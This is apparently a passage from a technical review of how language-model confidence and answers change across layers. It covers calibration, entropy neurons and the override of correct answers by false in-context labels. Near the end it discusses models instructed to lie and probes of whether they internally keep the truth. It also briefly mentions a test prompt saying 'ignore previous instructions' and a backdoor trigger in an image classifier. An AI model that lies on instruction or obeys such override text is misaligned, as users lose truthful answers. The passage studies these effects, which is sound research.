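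Scoring the final answer at every layer can also make an intermediate layer look well calibrated even if its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy is the same at every layer, while the probability of the final answer usually starts near zero. If that probability ends up above the accuracy, it must pass that level on the way, and around that layer average confidence matches accuracy. On maths problems in Bengali, where Llama was right 18% of the time, one measure of confidence had an ECE of 66.0% at the last layer and 1.6% at layer 23. The ECE at layer 23 may be low only because confidence there was low on every problem.

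The AUROC helps to show whether LACE did more than shift the general level of confidence. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On the multiple-choice questions, LACE raised it from 64% to 73% for Llama, so the intermediate layers added information about which answers were right. For Aya it stayed at 68%, and the gain was mostly in the general level of confidence.

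LACE needs labelled questions in each language. The researchers used 1,000, and 500 led to nearly the same choice of layers, but with 100 the overlap was only about half. LACE can also increase error where the last layer already works well. On the maths problems, it cut Llama's average error outside English from 38.4% to 19.3%, but raised the error in English from 14.8% to 18.1%.

### What post-training changes

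Instruction-tuned models are generally worse calibrated than the base models they come from. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports this whether or not the prompt uses the chat format, which points to the training itself. To find out where in the network the change occurs, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version on MMLU. They applied the logit lens to both models and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their distributions $p$ and $q$ over the answer options at each layer:

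$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q).$$

Unlike the KL divergence, it is the same in both directions, and with base-2 logarithms it lies between 0 and 1.

When the two models gave the same answer, their distributions stayed close through the intermediate layers, but the post-trained model ended up more confident, which Luo and colleagues call confidence drift. When the answers differed, the distributions were almost identical in early layers and then separated sharply at an intermediate layer, which they call process drift. Some separation was inevitable in these cases because the researchers selected them for their different final answers. The early similarity is also weak evidence, because the logit lens recovers so little from early states that two quite different models could look alike.

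Their method, Dual-Align, uses the base model to correct the post-trained one without labelled answers. It learns a single temperature, a number by which to divide all the final logits. This changes confidence but never the top answer. For each question, the method finds the layer $\ell^*$ at which the divergence between the models increases the most. If the increase is small, the method mainly matches the post-trained model's final distribution to the base model's. If it is large, the method gives more weight to matching a quantity computed from layer $\ell^*$ onwards:

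$$\mathrm{ISE} = -\sum_{\ell=\ell^*}^{L} q_\ell \ln q_\ell, \qquad q_\ell = \frac{e^{v_\ell}}{\sum_{j=\ell^*}^{L} e^{v_j}} .$$

Here $v_\ell$ is the predicted token's logit at layer $\ell$. Luo and colleagues call the quantity inferential stability entropy.

Dual-Align reduced the expected calibration error on MMLU from 10.8% to 2.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 16.7% to 2.4% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 23.8% to 5.2% for Gemma-3-27B. A temperature fitted on labelled answers reduced it to 1.5%, 2.3% and 5.2%. Dividing the final logits by a single number therefore removes most of the error, which suggests that on these questions post-training mainly makes those logits too large overall.

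The method's success is weaker evidence for the account of process drift. Inferential stability entropy is highest when the logits are equal at every layer and low when one layer's logit is much larger than the rest, so an inflated final logit is enough to produce a low value. This conflicts with Luo and colleagues' interpretation of a low value as a sign that the model commits early and then keeps a uniform, rigid confidence. The exact starting layer also seems to matter little. In one comparison on Llama, starting at three quarters of the depth for every question gave an ECE of 2.8%, compared with 2.4% when the layer was chosen separately for each question.

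*BaseCal* (2026) also uses the base model as a reference, recovering calibration from the post-trained model's hidden states. For open factual questions, *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) traces overconfidence in wrong answers to roughly the last 15% of layers.

### Fake news and changes of style

A late correction can fail when the input is misleading. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) asked three instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families whether news articles from three collections were real or fake. Each prompt ended with options A and B, whose order varied between articles so that a general preference for "A" would not distort the results.

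On the original articles, all nine combinations of model and collection showed the pattern Joshi and colleagues had found. In the 32-layer models, the answer emerged around layer 22, confidence rose above accuracy, and the last layers lowered confidence. Final accuracy and calibration were better on easier material. Llama ended with 86.9% accuracy and an expected calibration error of 1.6% on one collection, but with 59.6% and 17.3% on a collection of celebrity news.

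The researchers then used articles that a language model had rewritten, with fake ones in the style of CNN or *The New York Times* and real ones in the style of tabloids. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original value, and the ECE rose by 23 to 35 points. Under the most damaging set of rewrites, every combination did worse than chance.

Singh and colleagues describe the models as remaining just as confident on the rewritten articles, but their averages for Llama on the easier collection imply a small drop in confidence. Accuracy fell from 87% on the original articles to about 49% on the rewritten ones. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so final confidence was about 87% on the original articles and at most 82% on the rewritten ones. Confidence had been near 95% in the upper layers, so the last layers apparently still lowered it, but far too little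 to match accuracy. This would fit a correction that suits typical inputs and depends little on whether the particular answer is right.

Rewriting articles in a neutral or objective tone changed the ECE by between −3 and +10 points, while sensational or emotional rewrites raised it by 22 to 40 points. All the rewrites came from GPT-3.5, whose sensational articles may be unusually alike. Singh and colleagues also point out that such text might disrupt any task, and that asking the models to classify the same articles by topic would test this.

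### Dependence on the lens and the answer format

These studies found that confidence can change considerably in the last layers, even when the answer does not, but their results differ on how it changes. Joshi and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B's error on English questions rises between layers 25 and 28, whereas Zhou and colleagues found a steady fall in a closely related model. The two groups scored different answers and used different prompts. As written, the formulas of Zhou and colleagues and of Luo and colleagues also leave out the final normalization, which affects the size of the logits and therefore confidence.

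Some of the overconfidence in earlier layers may come from the lens. Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Depth Truncation*, cut off later layers of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, decoded what remained with the usual output step, and fitted the temperature that best corrected the result. The fitted temperature was 1.03 for the full model, meaning its confidence was about right, and rose to 1.91 when they removed layers. At a temperature of 1.91, odds of 20 to 1 between two tokens shrink to about 5 to 1. The output step is therefore overconfident on states unlike those it received in training, and an apparent late correction may partly be the state reaching the form that the output step requires.

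Recurrent models run the same block of layers several times. Dau and colleagues found that a model trained with a fixed number of repetitions became overconfident when it ran fewer. In Huginn, which was trained with varying numbers of repetitions, the temperature fitted to calibrate the output hardly changed over a 32-fold range of depth. They then trained a fixed-depth model for 1,000 more steps with varying depth, and the share of the performance loss that came from miscalibration fell from 29.9% to 5.1%. Training for 1,000 more steps at fixed depth made almost no difference.

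A tuned lens would probably show a smaller peak of overconfidence, partly because it is trained to match the final output. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) found that calibration error increased with depth in image classifiers with exits at several layers, so not all deep networks become better calibrated in their later layers.

Multiple-choice questions make accuracy easy to score, but the results depend on which tokens are counted as possible answers. Joshi and colleagues found that early layers score about 25%, which is chance. In the fake-news study, early layers score near zero because the most probable token in the whole vocabulary is usually an ordinary word. Singh and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the probabilities of A and B, and still found large effects of rewriting. But this change alone raised Mistral's final ECE from 4.8% to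 10.1% on one collection of original articles.

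## How the last layer adjusts confidence without changing the answer

A model can lower its confidence without changing its answer by shrinking all its logits by the same factor. Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 1. The softmax gives them probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Halving the logits to 2, 1 and 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The order is the same, but entropy rises from 0.52 to 0.91 nats.

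Setting the temperature to 2 lowers a model's confidence without changing its top-ranked token, but it applies the same adjustment to every prediction. A model would do better to lower its confidence more on some tokens than on others. Some neurons in the last layer do this through the normalization step just before the unembedding.

### How a longer vector shrinks the logits

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose that, after the subtraction, the vector is the sum of two perpendicular parts: $r$, which affects the logits, and $n$, which the unembedding maps to zero. For a vector with $d$ entries, and leaving out the learned scaling and shift, the logits are

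$$z = W_U \, \frac{r+n}{\sigma} = \sqrt{d}\; \frac{W_U\, r}{\sqrt{\|r\|^2 + \|n\|^2}} .$$

Making $n$ longer leaves the numerator unchanged and increases the denominator. If $r$ has length 10 and $n$ is zero, the whole vector has length 10. Adding an $n$ of length 17.3 brings the total length to 20, so every logit halves.

The directions that a matrix maps to zero form its null space. A null space is surprising in GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix, which turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits and could easily give every direction some effect. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) examined the matrix with a singular value decomposition, which finds a set of perpendicular input directions and measures how strongly the matrix stretches each one. Ranked from largest to smallest, these singular values drop sharply to near zero at around the 755th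 of the 768 directions. Moving the residual stream along the last dozen directions therefore hardly changes any logit. They call this an effective null space because the values are very small but not exactly zero.

Dropout during training seems to enlarge the unembedding matrix's effective null space. In two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout, the matrix had lower singular values in the version trained with it, and the difference was largest among the ten or so smallest values.

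### Finding entropy neurons

An MLP neuron computes one number, its activation, multiplies a fixed output vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) described GPT-2 neurons that were active in every run and called them regularization neurons, but did not link them to the entropy of the output.

The name "entropy neuron" comes from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). The researchers noticed a neuron in the last layer of a medium-sized GPT-2. Its output vector was among the longest in the model, but its effect on the logits varied less than any other neuron's. Weight decay penalises long vectors, so training would be unlikely to keep this one unless it was useful. When the researchers fixed the neuron's activation at higher values, the divisor in the final normalization rose steeply and entropy rose too, while the rank of the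 true next token hardly changed. A neuron in the previous layer wrote in nearly the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.886) and lowered both the divisor and the entropy.

Artificially setting a neuron's activation does not show that the model uses the neuron this way on ordinary text, as the paper acknowledges. Raising the activation sometimes lowered entropy, possibly because the residual stream already had a component opposite to the neuron's output. For example, if that component is −10 and the neuron adds 5, the vector gets shorter and the logits grow.

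Stolfo and colleagues searched the last layer of GPT-2 Small for neurons with long output vectors and little effect on the differences between logits. They measured the effect of an output vector $w$ by its cosine similarity with each token's row $u_t$ of the unembedding matrix, and took the variance over all tokens:

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w) = \mathrm{Var}_t\!\left( \frac{u_t \cdot w}{\|u_t\| \, \|w\|} \right).$$

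The variance is the right quantity because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Six neurons stood out, all writing almost exclusively into the effective null space.

To test whether these neurons act through the normalization, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average value and recorded how much the loss changed, up or down, over 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the measurement with the divisor frozen at its original value, so that the neuron could affect the logits only directly. The share of a neuron's effect that passes through the normalization is

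$$1 - \frac{\text{direct effect}}{\text{total effect}} .$$

For example, if the average change in loss is 0.010 normally and 0.002 with the divisor frozen, freezing it removes 80% of the effect. Freezing the divisor removed a large part of the entropy neurons' effect, in some cases nearly all of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. The share of the neurons' effect that passes through the normalization was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. In those two families, most of the candidate neurons' effect is therefore direct, and a pure change in scale explains it less well.

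### Why lower confidence can reduce the loss

The loss on a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Halving the logits from the opening example has the following effect.

| Token that comes next | Loss with logits 4, 2, 1 | Loss with logits halved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 0.17 | 0.46 | +0.29 |
| Ranked second | 2.17 | 1.46 | −0.71 |
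| Ranked third | 3.17 | 1.96 | −1.21 |

Hedging raises the loss a little when the model is right and lowers it more when the model is wrong. If the second token is correct whenever the first is not, halving the logits lowers the average loss as long as the first token is right less than about 71% of the time. A model that is right 84% of the time, as its original probability implies, should leave its logits unchanged.

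Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, one of the model's strongest entropy neurons, slightly raises the loss on correct predictions and prevents very large losses on confident mistakes. In one web text, GPT-2 confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity there reduced the loss.

Stolfo and colleagues then studied repeated text, where models tend to be very confident, using 100-token passages that each appeared twice in a row. GPT-2's loss and entropy fell during the second copy because it could predict most tokens by copying from the first. The activations of four of the six entropy neurons also changed substantially. When they capped neuron 2378 at its average activation from the first copy, entropy during the second copy fell by up to another 70%. Capping some of the others, such as 584 and 2123, raised entropy slightly, so entropy neurons do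 not all change confidence in the same direction.

In these artificial sequences copying is always correct, so the hedging should mostly raise the loss. It is more useful in ordinary text, where a repeated phrase can continue differently, as when a text mentions "Mr. Smith" and the next "Mr." introduces someone else. On 1,000 natural texts containing a repeated run of six tokens, capping neuron 2378 lowered entropy by up to 20%. Neuron 2870 is strongly active only on the first few tokens of a repetition, when it is least clear that the copying will continue.

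The neurons respond to induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Forcing the most important of these heads to attend to the text's first token cut the average activation of neuron 2378 from about 9 to about 4. Replacing the head's output with its average output during repetition reduced the activation only to about 8. The neuron therefore seems to respond mainly to a general signal that text is repeating, and less to the particular token the head copies. Supplying the same average output during the first copy of the text had little effect, so other components must also contribute to the signal.

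### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons act by changing the divisor, they should have no effect in a model whose divisor is constant. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) built such models from all four sizes of GPT-2 by replacing the standard deviation in every normalization step with a fixed number. Doing this everywhere at once ruins a model, so they changed one step at a time and fine-tuned in between. They also fine-tuned copies that kept LayerNorm for comparison. On a filtered text collection, the loss of the models without LayerNorm was only 0.03 to 0.10 nats higher than that of the best version with it.

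In every version of GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons stood out for their long output vectors, which still pointed mainly into the null space. Setting all three to their average activation lowered the original model's entropy by more than 3% and changed its loss by only about 0.1%. The effect was smaller in the fine-tuned copy with LayerNorm. In the model without LayerNorm, neither entropy nor loss changed measurably.

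The arithmetic nearly guarantees this outcome, since a vector in the null space can change the logits only by changing the divisor, which is held fixed. The experiment does confirm that the neurons' direct effect in GPT-2 Medium is negligible. It is weaker evidence of how much a model depends on them, because the fine-tuning also changed the rest of the network.

The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. GPT-2 Medium's average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, a drop of about 12%, and its expected calibration error rose from 1.9% to 3.4%. The three neurons account for only part of this, because disabling them in the original model lowers entropy by little more than 3%. In GPT-2 Small, disabling the top three neurons of the fine-tuned copy with LayerNorm lowered its entropy to that of the model without LayerNorm, but their losses still differed by about 0.06 nats. Baroni and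 colleagues conclude that other mechanisms must contribute, possibly because attention and MLP blocks receive inputs that vary more in size without LayerNorm.

GPT-2 XL behaved differently. Its calibration error rose only from 2.2% to 2.5%, and its entropy without LayerNorm was slightly higher than the fine-tuned copy's. Baroni and colleagues also report that disabling its top three entropy neurons affected confidence differently than in the smaller models, but the direction they describe conflicts with their result for GPT-2 Medium.

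Normalization also limits confidence by capping the size of the logits, since a normalized vector has a fixed length however large the residual stream becomes. A version of GPT-2 XL fine-tuned to work without normalization had a median loss close to the original model's on 10,000 text samples, but in three of them its loss on single tokens reached as much as 5 million nats. Those three samples contained combinations of characters missing from the fine-tuning data.

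The dependence on the divisor also affects how researchers measure other components' influence. A common shortcut multiplies a component's output by the unembedding and treats the divisor as fixed. For attention heads in the original GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues found that this estimate was off by 49% of the true effect on average. For an entropy neuron, it would miss most of the effect.

### What the whole last MLP does to a prediction

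A handful of the 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 Small's last MLP are entropy neurons, and the others can change the ranking of tokens. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) measures how the whole MLP changes the probability of the next token, using 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text. It sorts positions by how many of seven "consensus neurons" are active. Each is active on roughly 80–90% of tokens, and all seven tend to be active together where the context already makes the next token fairly predictable.

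| Consensus neurons active | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 206 | 3,051 | 12,617 | 34,155 | 69,625 | 77,950 |
| Average change in probability | +0.187 | +0.045 | +0.014 | −0.004 | −0.014 | −0.020 |

Balogh describes the MLP as harmful when five or more consensus neurons are active, as they are for 89% of the tokens. But the loss can fall even when the average probability of the correct token falls. Suppose the MLP lowers the probability of one correct token from 0.9 to 0.8 and raises that of another from 0.01 to 0.05. The average probability falls from 0.455 to 0.425, but the average loss also falls, from 2.36 to 1.61 nats, because the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

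Results in Balogh's companion paper, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), support this reading. Removing the MLP raises perplexity by 43.3% where the consensus breaks down, and still by 10.1% where it is complete. Even with all seven neurons active, the MLP moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of it 3,530 times, so the last layer changes many answers, more often for the better.

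Four of the neurons that Balogh singles out in *Darkness Visible* (584, 2123, 2378 and 2910) have the same numbers as entropy neurons found by Stolfo and colleagues, whose paper Balogh does not cite. Balogh places 2123 and 2910 in a group of five that pushes predictions towards function words such as "the" and "in". On the 11% of tokens where neuron 2123 is strongly active, this group supplies 54% of the length of the MLP's output, yet switching the group off raises perplexity by only 0.2%. Balogh attributes this small effect to the residual stream already containing what the group adds.

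The null space offers another explanation, at least for the two entropy neurons in the group. A vector that lies mostly in the unembedding's null space can be very long and still have little direct effect on the logits. Listing the tokens that such a vector favours describes only its small component outside the null space. The same caution applies to neurons 584 and 2378, which Balogh interprets as suppressing wrong candidates. Repeating Balogh's ablations with the divisor frozen would help distinguish the two explanations.

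### Newer and post-trained models

Most of the evidence comes from GPT-2, but the mechanism does not require LayerNorm, since RMSNorm also divides by the size of the vector. The entropy neurons in LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm, depended on the divisor about as much as those in GPT-2 Small.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, identified candidate entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which also use RMSNorm, and in three smaller models. These candidates made up at most 0.2% of the neurons in the last MLP. In Llama-3-8B, they had shorter output vectors than other neurons, so a search based on the long output vectors that first drew attention to entropy neurons in GPT-2 would miss them.

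The researchers tested these neurons on prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can copy "Italy" from the prompt or answer "France" from memory. Setting the entropy neurons to their average activation changed the source of the answer in at most 1% of cases. In three of the five models, this was still more than for nearly all random sets of neurons, and many of the changes were towards copying. For instance, after a prompt that falsely gave Kentucky's official language as Japanese, Phi-1.5 switched its answer from "English" to "Japanese".

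The models always chose their top token, and scaling all the logits equally cannot change which token that is. The changes in the source of the answer must therefore come from the neurons' small direct effect on the logits, perhaps where two candidates were almost tied. This effect may no longer be small at extreme activations. Setting the neurons in Llama-3-8B to three standard deviations above their average changed the source of the answer in 99.5% of cases.

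Entropy neurons may not explain why post-training makes models overconfident. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions and found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with very similar output weights. The paper concludes that these neurons cannot account for the difference in confidence. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because post-training could change the signals that reach the neurons, and therefore their activations, while barely changing their output weights. The study did not test this by disabling the neurons. It also searched only among neurons with long output vectors, a criterion that fails in Llama-3-8B.

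### A partial explanation of calibration

Stolfo and colleagues expect that models regulate confidence through many components besides entropy neurons. They describe token frequency neurons, which act directly on the logits to move the output towards or away from overall token frequencies. Earlier layers can also write into the null space, as the neuron in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 Medium did. The late correction that Joshi and colleagues saw on exam questions spans several layers, so neurons in the last MLP could produce only its final part.

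*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theory that suggests why a model might have several such mechanisms. It links calibration to the training loss, because if a simple adjustment of the output could lower the loss, further training should find it. If a model is consistently overconfident when text repeats, an entropy neuron can make such an adjustment by lowering all the logits during repetition. The theory predicts calibration only where the model can easily learn how its own answers to a question are distributed, and only after training on next-token prediction or supervised examples. Reinforcement learning optimises a different objective, so it can make a model overconfident even if the neurons that used to correct its confidence remain.

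## When early layers are right and later layers override them

Late layers sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, so the model would have done better to stop at an earlier layer. Researchers call this overthinking, which here refers to layers, not to long written reasoning.

### Overthinking in image classifiers

The term "overthinking" comes from research on image recognition. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019) attached six small classifiers to the inner layers of trained networks, which gave them seven predictions for each image, including the final one. By their definition, a network overthinks an image if any internal classifier labels it correctly. The overthinking only wastes computation if the final label is also correct, but is destructive if the final label is wrong.

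To measure the accuracy lost this way, they count an image as correct if at least one of the seven predictions is right, and subtract the network's ordinary accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy lost} = P(\text{at least one prediction is right}) - P(\text{the final prediction is right}).$$

A network called VGG-16 labelled 59% of the images in a 200-class dataset correctly, but the prediction from at least one of its layers was right for 75% of them. The loss in accuracy was 4, 13 and 14 percentage points on the study's three datasets, and was larger on the harder ones.

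These figures are upper limits, because recovering the lost accuracy would require knowing which prediction to trust. The best internal classifier in VGG-16 was right 59.3% of the time, barely more often than the full network. The measure is also useless for tasks with few classes, because seven random guesses on a two-option question would include the right answer 99% of the time. A fairer test for language models compares the accuracy of one intermediate layer with the accuracy of the last layer.

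Kaya and colleagues also examined a network that an attacker had trained to output "dog" for any picture with a small white square in one corner. On such pictures, the fourth, fifth and sixth internal classifiers were right 87%, 76% and 38% of the time, and the final layer only 12%. The square was in the input from the start, but it dominated the predictions only in the late layers.

### False examples in the prompt

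Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found a similar pattern in language models. They gave the models prompts with up to 40 labelled examples from a classification task, followed by a new input to classify. In some prompts, all the labels were correct. In others, they replaced each class's label with another class's, so in a film-review task every positive review was labelled "Negative" and every negative one "Positive".

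The study covered 14 datasets on topics such as sentiment, hate speech, paraphrases and news categories. The 11 models were GPT-2 XL, GPT-J (6 billion parameters), GPT-NeoX (20 billion), instruction-tuned versions of these three, four Pythia models and Llama-2-7B.

The researchers scored the models by "calibrated accuracy". On a task with two classes, a prediction counts as right if the correct label's probability is higher than that label's median probability over the whole dataset. This corrects for a model's general preference for one of the labels, and has little to do with calibration in the sense of confidence matching accuracy.

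GPT-J's calibrated accuracy was 28 percentage points lower with 40 falsely labeled examples than with 40 correctly labeled ones. The gap was 15 points with random labels and 12 points when half the labels were false. On tasks with more than two classes, the model increasingly chose the particular wrong label that the examples implied, doing so twice as often after 40 examples as at the start, so confusion alone does not explain the lower accuracy.

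Halawi and colleagues then applied the logit lens after every layer. In early layers, accuracy was about the same for both kinds of prompt. At what they call the critical layer, the accuracies diverged, rising further with correct labels and falling with false ones. They located this layer where the gap first reached half its final size. In GPT-J, it came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. In Pythia 6.9B it was layer 9, and in Llama-2-7B it lay between layers 13 and 17.

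Next they set the output of all the later layers to zero, which amounts to stopping the model early. The table shows calibrated accuracy averaged over the 14 datasets.

| | GPT-J | GPT-2 XL | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers kept | 16 of 28 | 30 of 48 | 32 of 44 |
| False labels, full model | 37.4% | 42.0% | 45.2% |
| False labels, stopped early | 47.7% | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| Correct labels, full model | 65.5% | 54.2% | 61.7% |
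| Correct labels, stopped early | 64.0% | 53.7% | 62.2% |
| Gap, full model (points) | 28.1 | 12.2 | 16.5 |
| Gap, stopped early (points) | 16.3 | 9.1 | 16.1 |

In GPT-J, stopping early raised accuracy under false labels by 10 points and lowered it by 1.5 points under correct ones. In GPT-NeoX, the gain under false labels was less than one point, which is smaller than the standard error of about 1.5 points. One reason may be that layer 32 is too late to stop. In the instruction-tuned version of GPT-NeoX, the curves for correct and false labels separate between layers 10 and 13, so the false labels had probably had most of their effect long before layer 32. The nearly unchanged gap of 16 points between correct and false labels fits this explanation.

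### Which models and prompts show the effect

The benefit of stopping early varies a good deal between models. Halawi and colleagues tested 14 datasets and two artificial tasks, and for each model they reported a layer at which stopping beat the full model on most of the 16. Llama-2-7B did better when stopped early on all 16 tasks, GPT-J on 15, GPT-NeoX on 14, GPT-2 XL on 13, Pythia 2.8B on 12, and the other three Pythia models and the instruction-tuned GPT-NeoX on 11 each. If stopping early made no difference, 11 or more successes in 16 would happen by chance about 10% of the time, and choosing the layer favourably would make this more likely. The evidence for each of the four models with 11 is therefore weak on its own, though all four results favour stopping early.

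The wording of the prompt matters too. The researchers tried 15 formats for the film-review task. With false labels, accuracy rose and then fell across the layers in ten formats, but not in four others. The remaining format gave poor results even with correct labels.

The logit lens works poorly on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, so Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment on these models with the tuned lens. They again observed overthinking, for example in a BLOOM model with 560 million parameters. Using the tuned lens makes this result more convincing, because it tends towards the model's final output and so should, if anything, show the false label too early and hide the effect.

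Halawi and colleagues also ran a preliminary test with prompts that begin by telling the model to ignore previous instructions and output "NONE". On eight tasks, GPT-NeoX was more accurate when stopped at layer 20 than when run through all its layers.

### Attention heads that copy false labels

In GPT-J, the late layers lower accuracy under false labels mainly through their attention heads. Zeroing only the attention heads after layer 16 raised accuracy to 47.6%, almost as much as removing the layers completely did. Zeroing only the MLP blocks raised it to just 38.0%. GPT-NeoX again differed. Zeroing its late attention heads slightly lowered accuracy, from 45.2% to 44.4%.

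Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that work like induction heads but match examples of the same category instead of repeated tokens. In their artificial task of sorting objects into plants, sports and animals, a prompt might label "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" as sports. When the model then classifies "beet", a false induction head attends to the labels of the other vegetables and makes "sport" more likely.

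To find such heads, they calculated a prefix-matching score. Let $a_i$ be the attention that a head pays to the label of example $i$ when the model classifies the new input $x$, and let $K$ be the number of possible labels. The score is

$$\mathrm{PM} = \sum_{\text{same class as } x} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{\text{other classes}} a_i .$$

With three possible labels, a head that puts 60% of its attention on the labels of other vegetables and 20% on the remaining two labels combined scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that puts 30% on each of the three labels scores zero. In the models examined, scores were low in the early layers and rose around the critical layers.

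The researchers then set the output of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of its heads, to zero. On the 14 datasets, this reduced the accuracy gap between correct and false labels by 38.9% on average and lowered accuracy under correct labels by only 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely reduced the gap and sometimes widened it. The researchers had chosen the heads using only the artificial task, so the copying does not depend on one kind of text.

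The results behind the average differ widely between datasets. Because it is an average of percentages, a dataset with a small gap counts as much as one with a large gap. On one set of paraphrases, even removing the random heads reduced the gap by 23%. When only half of the examples had false labels, removing the five chosen heads reduced the gap by 15% on average.

In a final test, the researchers applied the logit lens to each head's output alone to see whether the heads promote the labels they attend to. On average, the five heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's. Among 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The 6.5 shows the direction of the heads' influence better than its size, because normalizing each head's output separately removes any information about how small it is compared with the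 whole residual stream.

Zeroing the outputs of the five heads closes less than half of the gap. The rest may come from other components or from harm done by the zeroing itself, so Halawi and colleagues suggest replacing each head's output with its average instead.

### Does the model know the right answer?

Halawi and colleagues began by conjecturing that a model given a harmful prompt encodes the right answer internally but imitates the wrong one. Their findings fit this conjecture, but other explanations also fit at least some of the results.

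Alternatively, the model may have learned that "Positive" and "Negative" have swapped meanings in this task, as a reader might on seeing every positive review labeled "Negative". To test this, the researchers replaced the two labels in the film-review task with the letters A and B, which have no prior connection with sentiment. The later layers again followed the examples, but the intermediate layers no longer did better than chance. Their right answers with the original labels therefore depended on what "Positive" and "Negative" ordinarily mean.

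This rules out the idea that the model treats the labels as arbitrary symbols throughout, though the control covers only one dataset. The later layers may still be applying the new convention correctly, in which case "Negative" is the right response to the prompt even though it is a false description of the review.

The intermediate layers may be right only because the false labels have not yet affected them. The evidence supports this explanation, since accuracy before the critical layer hardly depends on whether the labels are correct, and the heads that compare examples by class appear around that layer. If this explanation is right, the state at layer 13 of GPT-J would contain the answer the model tends to give without misleading examples. One could call this knowledge, but it is not a judgement that the model forms after processing the examples and then suppresses.

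The scoring method may also favour early layers. If a layer gives "Positive" a probability of 0.65 for every good review and 0.60 for every bad one, its calibrated accuracy on a balanced dataset is 100%, because the good reviews all lie above the median and the bad ones below it. But a model that stopped at this layer would always answer "Positive" and be right only half the time. Without calibration, GPT-J's accuracy in early layers was much noisier and on some datasets no better than the baseline. Overthinking still appeared on most datasets, so calibration exaggerates a real effect.

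*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) uses early exit as a safeguard against misleading prompts. It reports that early layers are often overconfident in wrong answers, so its method allows exits only in the second half of the network.

Stopping early sometimes helps even when every label is correct. Halawi and colleagues report that exiting at the critical layer improved performance on a majority of datasets in all their models. They suggest that the late layers serve general text prediction, which may not suit a classification task. When stopping early helps under false labels, avoiding those labels therefore does not always account for the whole gain. In GPT-NeoX, removing the last 12 layers raised accuracy by 0.9 points with false labels and by 0.5 points with correct ones, a difference of only 0.4 points. In GPT-J, accuracy rose by 10.3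 points with false labels and fell by 1.5 points with correct ones, so a general weakness of late layers cannot explain the gain.

### Instructions to lie

A prompt can also include an explicit instruction to answer falsely. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025), models judged whether statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" were true. The prompt described the model as an honest assistant, a dishonest one that must answer incorrectly, or simply an assistant.

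Not every model followed the instruction to answer dishonestly. On simple statements, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 97% with the neutral prompt to 10% with the dishonest one, so it consistently gave wrong answers. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell to 49%, about chance. Mistral-7B's stayed at 92%, although the paper describes all its models as readily following the instruction.

Long and colleagues trained probes to predict the answers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B from the models' internal states. The probes worked well with all three prompts and were most accurate around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. The researchers take this to mean that the factual information survives and that later layers only change which token the model outputs.

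The probes cannot establish that later layers override a correct answer from earlier ones. When a question has two possible answers, the instructed lie is always the opposite of the truth, so any state that reveals one also reveals the other. The researchers also trained a separate probe for each prompt. Training a probe on honest answers and applying it to the states of a model told to lie would be more informative. If that probe indicated the true answer at layer 14 and the false one at layer 25, that would be evidence of overriding.

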